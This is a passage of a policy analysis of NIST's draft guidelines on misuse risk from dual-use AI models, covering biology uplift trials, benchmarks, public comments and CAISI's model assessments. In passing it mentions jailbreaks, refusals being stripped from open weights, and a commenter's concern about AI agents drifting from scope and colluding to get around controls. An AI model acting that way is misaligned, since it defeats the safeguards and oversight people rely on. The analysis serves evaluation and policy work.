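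How large an effect would matter is partly a matter of opinion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the laboratory trial described below and associated a fivefold uplift with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### A laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together modelled the production of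 a virus, using harmless materials. They had no instructor or written procedure.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The design followed much of AISI's advice. Participants had four hours of training in using models and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The two groups worked in separate spaces, and the people assessing the results didn't know who had used a model. But there was no expert group, and the sample turned out to be too small. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one, which would have required about 75 people per group. At the control group's actual rate of 6.6%, the formula above gives about 320 per group to detect a doubling. The 95% confidence interval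 ran from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate, so a fivefold uplift looks unlikely, but the trial could not rule out a doubling.

The results support AISI's advice to use several measures. In one core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group (P = 0.059), and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. More of the model group also reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In a pooled analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models therefore probably provided a modest uplift.

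### Why the benchmarks looked worse

OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the trial, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists in their own specialties on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical laboratory questions. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported this result in an article by one of the trial's authors. A developer looking only at that score would have expected far more uplift than the trial found.

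Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on benchmarks instead of in a laboratory. Ten people without a science or engineering background answered written questions, alternating between working with and without models, and 47 with a technical background did longer computing tasks. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. The experts could not use models and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so they might have done better with more time. Only ten people answered the written questions, so the results may depend heavily on who those people were.

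Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so some of the models' ability was lost before any lab work began. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not notice wrong answers or know what to ask next. In their trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Heavier use of models did not predict success in growing cells.

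AISI tells developers to err on the side of caution when results conflict, but it also regards laboratory studies as better evidence than benchmarks. In this case, the two pieces of advice lead to different conclusions. Caution seems right, since the trial was too small to rule out a doubling and the models in it are now more than a year old. But this means a developer could hardly use a trial of this size to clear a new model.

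The plan to start with cheap tests is a bigger problem. It works when weak models fail those tests and need no further study. But models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so leading models rarely score low enough to skip further study, and the next step is slow. According to METR, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, while companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out during the trial.

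METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run in between. AISI similarly suggested that developers build benchmarks around the capabilities that yearly laboratory studies find critical. This approach would work best for models whose developers can still tighten safeguards after release, which they can't do once people have downloaded the weights. The trial also covered only novices. Trials with expert teams, who ranked first in some versions of the earlier example, would be harder to run.

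### Comparing a model with a proxy model

A developer that can't afford a laboratory study can compare its model with a proxy model that researchers understand better. In AISI's example, laboratory studies have found that model A gives meaningful uplift in making a virus. Model B scores significantly lower than model A on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, so model B's developer might conclude that the model's risk is manageable.

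That conclusion doesn't follow, because B may be less helpful than A and still too helpful. If uplift becomes worrying at a score of 40%, and A scores 70% and B 50%, then B is far below A but still above the worrying level. A much more informative comparison would be with a model that a sufficiently large laboratory study had found *not* to give worrying uplift. If B scored no higher than that model, its developer would have some reason for confidence.

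Even this better comparison depends on several assumptions. One is that higher scores go with more uplift, which the laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt. A model with weaker factual knowledge might help novices more if it were better at explaining things or interpreting photographs of their work. Another is that both models were given the same test under the same conditions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives results for only the text questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, leaving out the 172 of 279 that need images, so its scores can't be compared directly with scores on the full test.

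A low score must also reflect a lasting weakness. *Same Biology, Different Scores* compared tasks that had the same scientific content but differed in whether the model had to write code. It found preliminary evidence that trouble with code could account for much of the models' failure, and better software could fix that trouble after release. AISI recognises that users may find ways to improve a model and suggests forecasting those gains. Finally, the two models must have similar safeguards and access. A slightly weaker model with downloadable weights could pose more risk than a stronger one behind a well-monitored API.

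*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that Code World Model scored at or below other open models on the Virology Capabilities Test and a similar test on human pathogens, and roughly level with human experts. The comparison with other open models suggests that releasing it would add little risk, since people could already download something as capable, but it doesn't show that any of these models is safe. If every developer compares its model only with the last one released, and nobody runs a laboratory study, the comparisons never establish how much help the models give.

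### Helping people use biological AI models

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also asked for tests of whether general-purpose models can help people misuse specialised biological AI models. It argued that the specialised models could raise the maximum harm from an attack, but that non-experts would need help to use them. D.2 mentions specialised models only briefly, as tools that testers might connect to a general-purpose model.

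Researchers have since begun to build such tests. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* is a benchmark of how well general-purpose models can use biological AI models for protein design. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven models as agents. Many scored around 80% when choosing a suitable tool for a given function, but all did worse when the question was part of a realistic scenario. The agents could operate the two tools in the study, but not reliably. They often failed because they made mistakes in handling data or in working on their own. Giving them more biological detail did not consistently help.

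Lee and colleagues also found that the leading closed models often refused the riskier tasks, or that content filters blocked them. A low score on such a test may therefore reflect the safeguards rather than the model's ability. To find out which, a developer would have to test a version without safeguards, as AISI suggests in its advice on red-teaming. Outside researchers usually can't do this with a closed model.

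## What became of the draft after January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the main mandate for the guidelines, on 20 January 2025, but NIST kept the second draft open for comment until 15 March. It left that deadline in place when it edited its announcement of the draft on 4 February. People who commented after the revocation did so without knowing whether the new administration wanted the guidelines.

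### Comments in the second round

Most of the requests fitted the existing structure of the guidelines. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a non-profit that works on civil rights and civil liberties, called the second draft a marked improvement on the first and asked mainly for more outside scrutiny. AISI had already recommended that developers involve experts in writing threat profiles, designing tests and red-teaming, but CDT worried that companies would rely on their own employees, who have a strong interest in the result. It wanted AISI to recommend independent experts for each of these tasks, with protections for sensitive information, and to have developers give independent evaluators access before release.

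This request matters a lot for Appendix D, where each company decides for itself how much chemical and biological risk is acceptable. CDT also wanted social scientists among the experts, because a good threat profile depends on how attackers behave as well as on what the model can do. The ranking of scenarios in the earlier example depended on how many people would attempt misuse, which biologists have no special knowledge of.

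The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) asked AISI to recommend that companies decide what level of risk is unacceptable before they measure it. This would have restored much of what AISI removed from Practice 2.1 after the first round. A company that sees the results first can choose a limit that its model happens to meet. Schuett and colleagues' objection to risk thresholds still applies, but the capability thresholds they preferred would also prevent this if companies chose them in advance.

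The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit think tank, focused more on what happens after release. Its *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) proposed a new Practice 6.6, under which developers would keep checking how well they detect and respond to misuse. They would study the cases they caught, the cases they missed at first, and the reasons some safeguards failed, then share the lessons with other companies. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had asked how a developer would know that its safeguards work, and Practice 6.6 would have given part of the answer. The practice would work better for common kinds of misuse than for biological attacks, which are so rare that a developer may never learn which ones it missed.

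To protect ordinary users' privacy, CDT did not want developers to read conversations indiscriminately in search of misuse. It recommended techniques that show developers only anonymised, aggregated prompts, and noted that at least one major developer had begun to build them. These techniques suit the study of broad patterns, such as a new jailbreak spreading among users, but are poorly suited to the upper access tiers in Appendix D. There, the developer is looking for one dangerous person among many legitimate scientists, and somebody eventually has to read what that person wrote. A reasonable compromise would be for staff to read only conversations flagged by software, but AISI would have had to explain when a flag justifies a closer look.

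Two of the groups found the advice on documentation too vague. CDT asked AISI to explain the purpose of each recommended document, since a company's internal record needs a different form from a report for outsiders. It also wanted AISI to have developers consult the intended readers. The Center for AI Policy asked which documents developers should share beyond their public transparency reports. It also asked for reports of security incidents as well as confirmed misuse, protection from retaliation for employees who raise safety concerns in good faith, and an appendix with examples of deployment strategies at different levels of openness.

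The commenters disagreed about scope. Johns Hopkins wanted the guidelines to cover accidents, while CDT thought one document could not practically address every risk and that it would be enough for AISI to state the limits clearly. The Center for AI Policy accepted the focus on misuse but asked for a companion document on misalignment (models pursuing the wrong goals) and loss of control (models escaping human direction).

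The Institute for Security and Technology asked AISI to treat an AI model as a possible insider threat, citing AI agents that drift from their intended scope and perhaps collude with other agents to get around controls. It conceded that research on this was underdeveloped. The guidelines define misuse as something people do deliberately, so the idea would have fit better in a separate document.

The think tank also explained why a company might follow voluntary guidelines. One reason was that a company that already meets the relevant standards is better placed to win federal contracts. That link between standards and contracts has since become a little more concrete. According to NIST, its AI centre signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement.

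### From AISI to CAISI to CAISSI

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to develop an AI action plan and review what agencies had done under the old order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established AISI as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He argued that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said such standards would no longer hold innovators back.

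This description of NIST AI 800-1 was mostly unfair. The guidelines were voluntary and concerned weapons and cyberattacks, not political speech. The complaint about regulation had more substance, because states could write NIST guidance into law, as SIIA had warned in 2024.

Chemical and biological risk stayed on the centre's agenda after the word "safety" was dropped from its name. Lutnick listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as demonstrable risks for CAISI to evaluate. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the centre a leading role in testing advanced models for national-security risks, in partnership with their developers. The plan also called for federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. A similar safeguard in part D.3 of Appendix D is for AI developers to help the suppliers, whereas the plan puts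 the obligation on the buyers.

The centre also kept working with companies after the change. In February 2025, while it was still AISI, it agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations for governments and businesses. The first result appeared 20 months later, when the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described the centre as "recently renamed" on 28 October. To match the new name, NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, in some places where it used to write "AI".

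Marcus (2026) argued in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the administration was denouncing AI regulation while regulating AI through a secret framework for evaluating which leading models companies could release. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the policy under freedom of information law and sued to obtain it. The government handed over 132 pages, but according to Marcus they revealed very little.

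The government has good reasons to keep some of this material secret, especially descriptions of how an attack might work. But it could follow the advice AISI gave developers in Appendix D by publishing the general framework and keeping the sensitive details private.

### Chemistry and biology in the centre's tests

The model assessments CAISI has published since 2025 are mostly of Chinese models, with American ones included for comparison. They cover hacking much more than chemistry or biology. For instance, CAISI and its British counterpart concentrated on cyber capabilities in their joint assessment of Kimi K3. NIST reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

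CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers biology in more detail. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI gave it a private set of sensitive biological questions and recorded how often it complied and how much relevant detail it provided. GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones. Publicly available jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

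CAISI was testing safeguards and did not check whether the answers were correct. A model that gave a wrong answer to every question instead of refusing would have done badly, even though it would be of little use to an attacker. A good result would not have been very reassuring for an open-weight model. As CAISI pointed out, people who download the weights can remove the model's tendency to refuse, so a test with prompts alone gives only a lower bound on how easily they could misuse it.

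Chemistry appeared only in two general science benchmarks, alongside physics and biology. The five models in the comparison scored between 73.5% and 83.0% on FrontierScience, which uses problems in the style of international science olympiads. They scored between 90.4% and 95.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Under part D.2, these tasks count as simpler than misuse, so such high scores provide little evidence about the risk.

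CAISI did what AISI had advised in one respect. It switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests, when it measured their capabilities, and switched them back on when it measured how well they resisted misuse. This at least partly prevents refusals from being mistaken for a lack of capability, though CAISI did not remove the refusals that developers had trained into the models themselves.

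The centre's work on chemical and biological risk goes beyond these assessments. The news site CyberScoop reported that, according to OpenAI, government institutes cooperating with the company, including NIST's, had studied ChatGPT's capabilities in chemistry and biology. If the centre has run laboratory studies like those in D.2, it has not included them in its public model assessments.

DualChem, the benchmark that came out of the Scale partnership, is the closest public match to Appendix D. Its 600 questions cover areas such as molecular design, synthesis procedures and information management. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could serve a good or a bad purpose, while most existing benchmarks in this area use openly harmful requests. Scale told FedScoop that the government had chosen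 chemistry as the first subject.

Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered roughly 50% of the questions correctly on average. The best scored about 67%. The models' assessments of how serious a question was often differed from those of experts. More worryingly, the models usually answered even when they identified a possible dual use. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

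That finding supports the access tiers in D.3. If a model can't reliably distinguish high-risk requests from ordinary ones, the developer has to separate them some other way, for instance by checking who is asking. The finding also makes Table D.4 more useful, since developers could train models or filters on categories like those in the table.

DualChem measures less than its publicity suggests, however. Scale's research lead said the aim was to find out how much uplift a novice could get from a model, but the reported scores are for models answering questions and don't show what a novice would do with the answers. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found a large gap between the two. Scale does keep the questions private, so developers can't train their models on them, deliberately or by accident.

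### The draft's formal status

NIST appears to have left AI 800-1 as a draft. In March 2026, its web page for the institute's guidance, *Guidelines* (2024), still listed the second draft under the AISI name, with an invitation to comment by March 2025. In early December 2026, NIST's list of the centre's updates included the release of the second draft but no final version, third draft or notice of withdrawal.

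The guidance would have been voluntary even in final form, so developers can use the second draft much as they could have used a finished version. But an unfinished document is a weaker basis for a law or a contract, and this one grows less accurate as models improve. Its mismatched cross-references remain, and the second-round comments have not led to a new version.

The centre continued to publish guidance, mostly about measurement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026, with advice on choosing and running benchmarks and reporting the results. NIST AI 800-3 covers the statistics of evaluation and recommends that evaluators state which statistical model they use. Executive Gov, a trade news site, reported that it favours a family of models that can estimate uncertainty more precisely. NIST AI 800-4 reviews current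 practices and problems in monitoring AI systems after release.

These documents develop parts of the second draft, especially its material on testing and Objective 6. They are easier to reconcile with the new policy because they cover how to measure well without setting out when a company should hold back a model. The draft's harder advice, on threat profiles, safeguards and when to delay a release, has no obvious successor on NIST's list.

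### The new draft on uplift

When CAISI released AI 800-2, it said it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. On 24 November 2026, CAISSI published a draft, SP 2400-801, called "Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) set a deadline of 22 February 2027 for comments.

The number suggests a connection with the old guidelines. On 9 November, NIST (2026) had released a draft titled *Adversarial Machine Learning, A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* as SP 2400-102. An earlier NIST report with the same title was numbered AI 100-2. If NIST renumbers the 800 series in the same way, AI 800-1 becomes SP 2400-801.

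However, one example is weak evidence for a rule, and the taxonomy kept its title when its number changed. "Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models" and "Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift" are titles for rather different documents. The first describes a whole process, from forecasting a model's capabilities to reporting misuse, while uplift studies were one of four kinds of test in D.2. The new draft could be a replacement with a much narrower subject or the first document in a new series, and the shared digits don't show which. It is also unclear from the title whether the draft deals with chemical and biological risk, since researchers can measure uplift in any field where people use AI.

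A guide to uplift studies could add much to D.2, especially on sample size. It could recommend that researchers state in advance the smallest effect that would change a decision about release, and that they run a small pilot to find out how often people succeed without a model. Such a pilot might have shown Hong and colleagues that their sample was too small.
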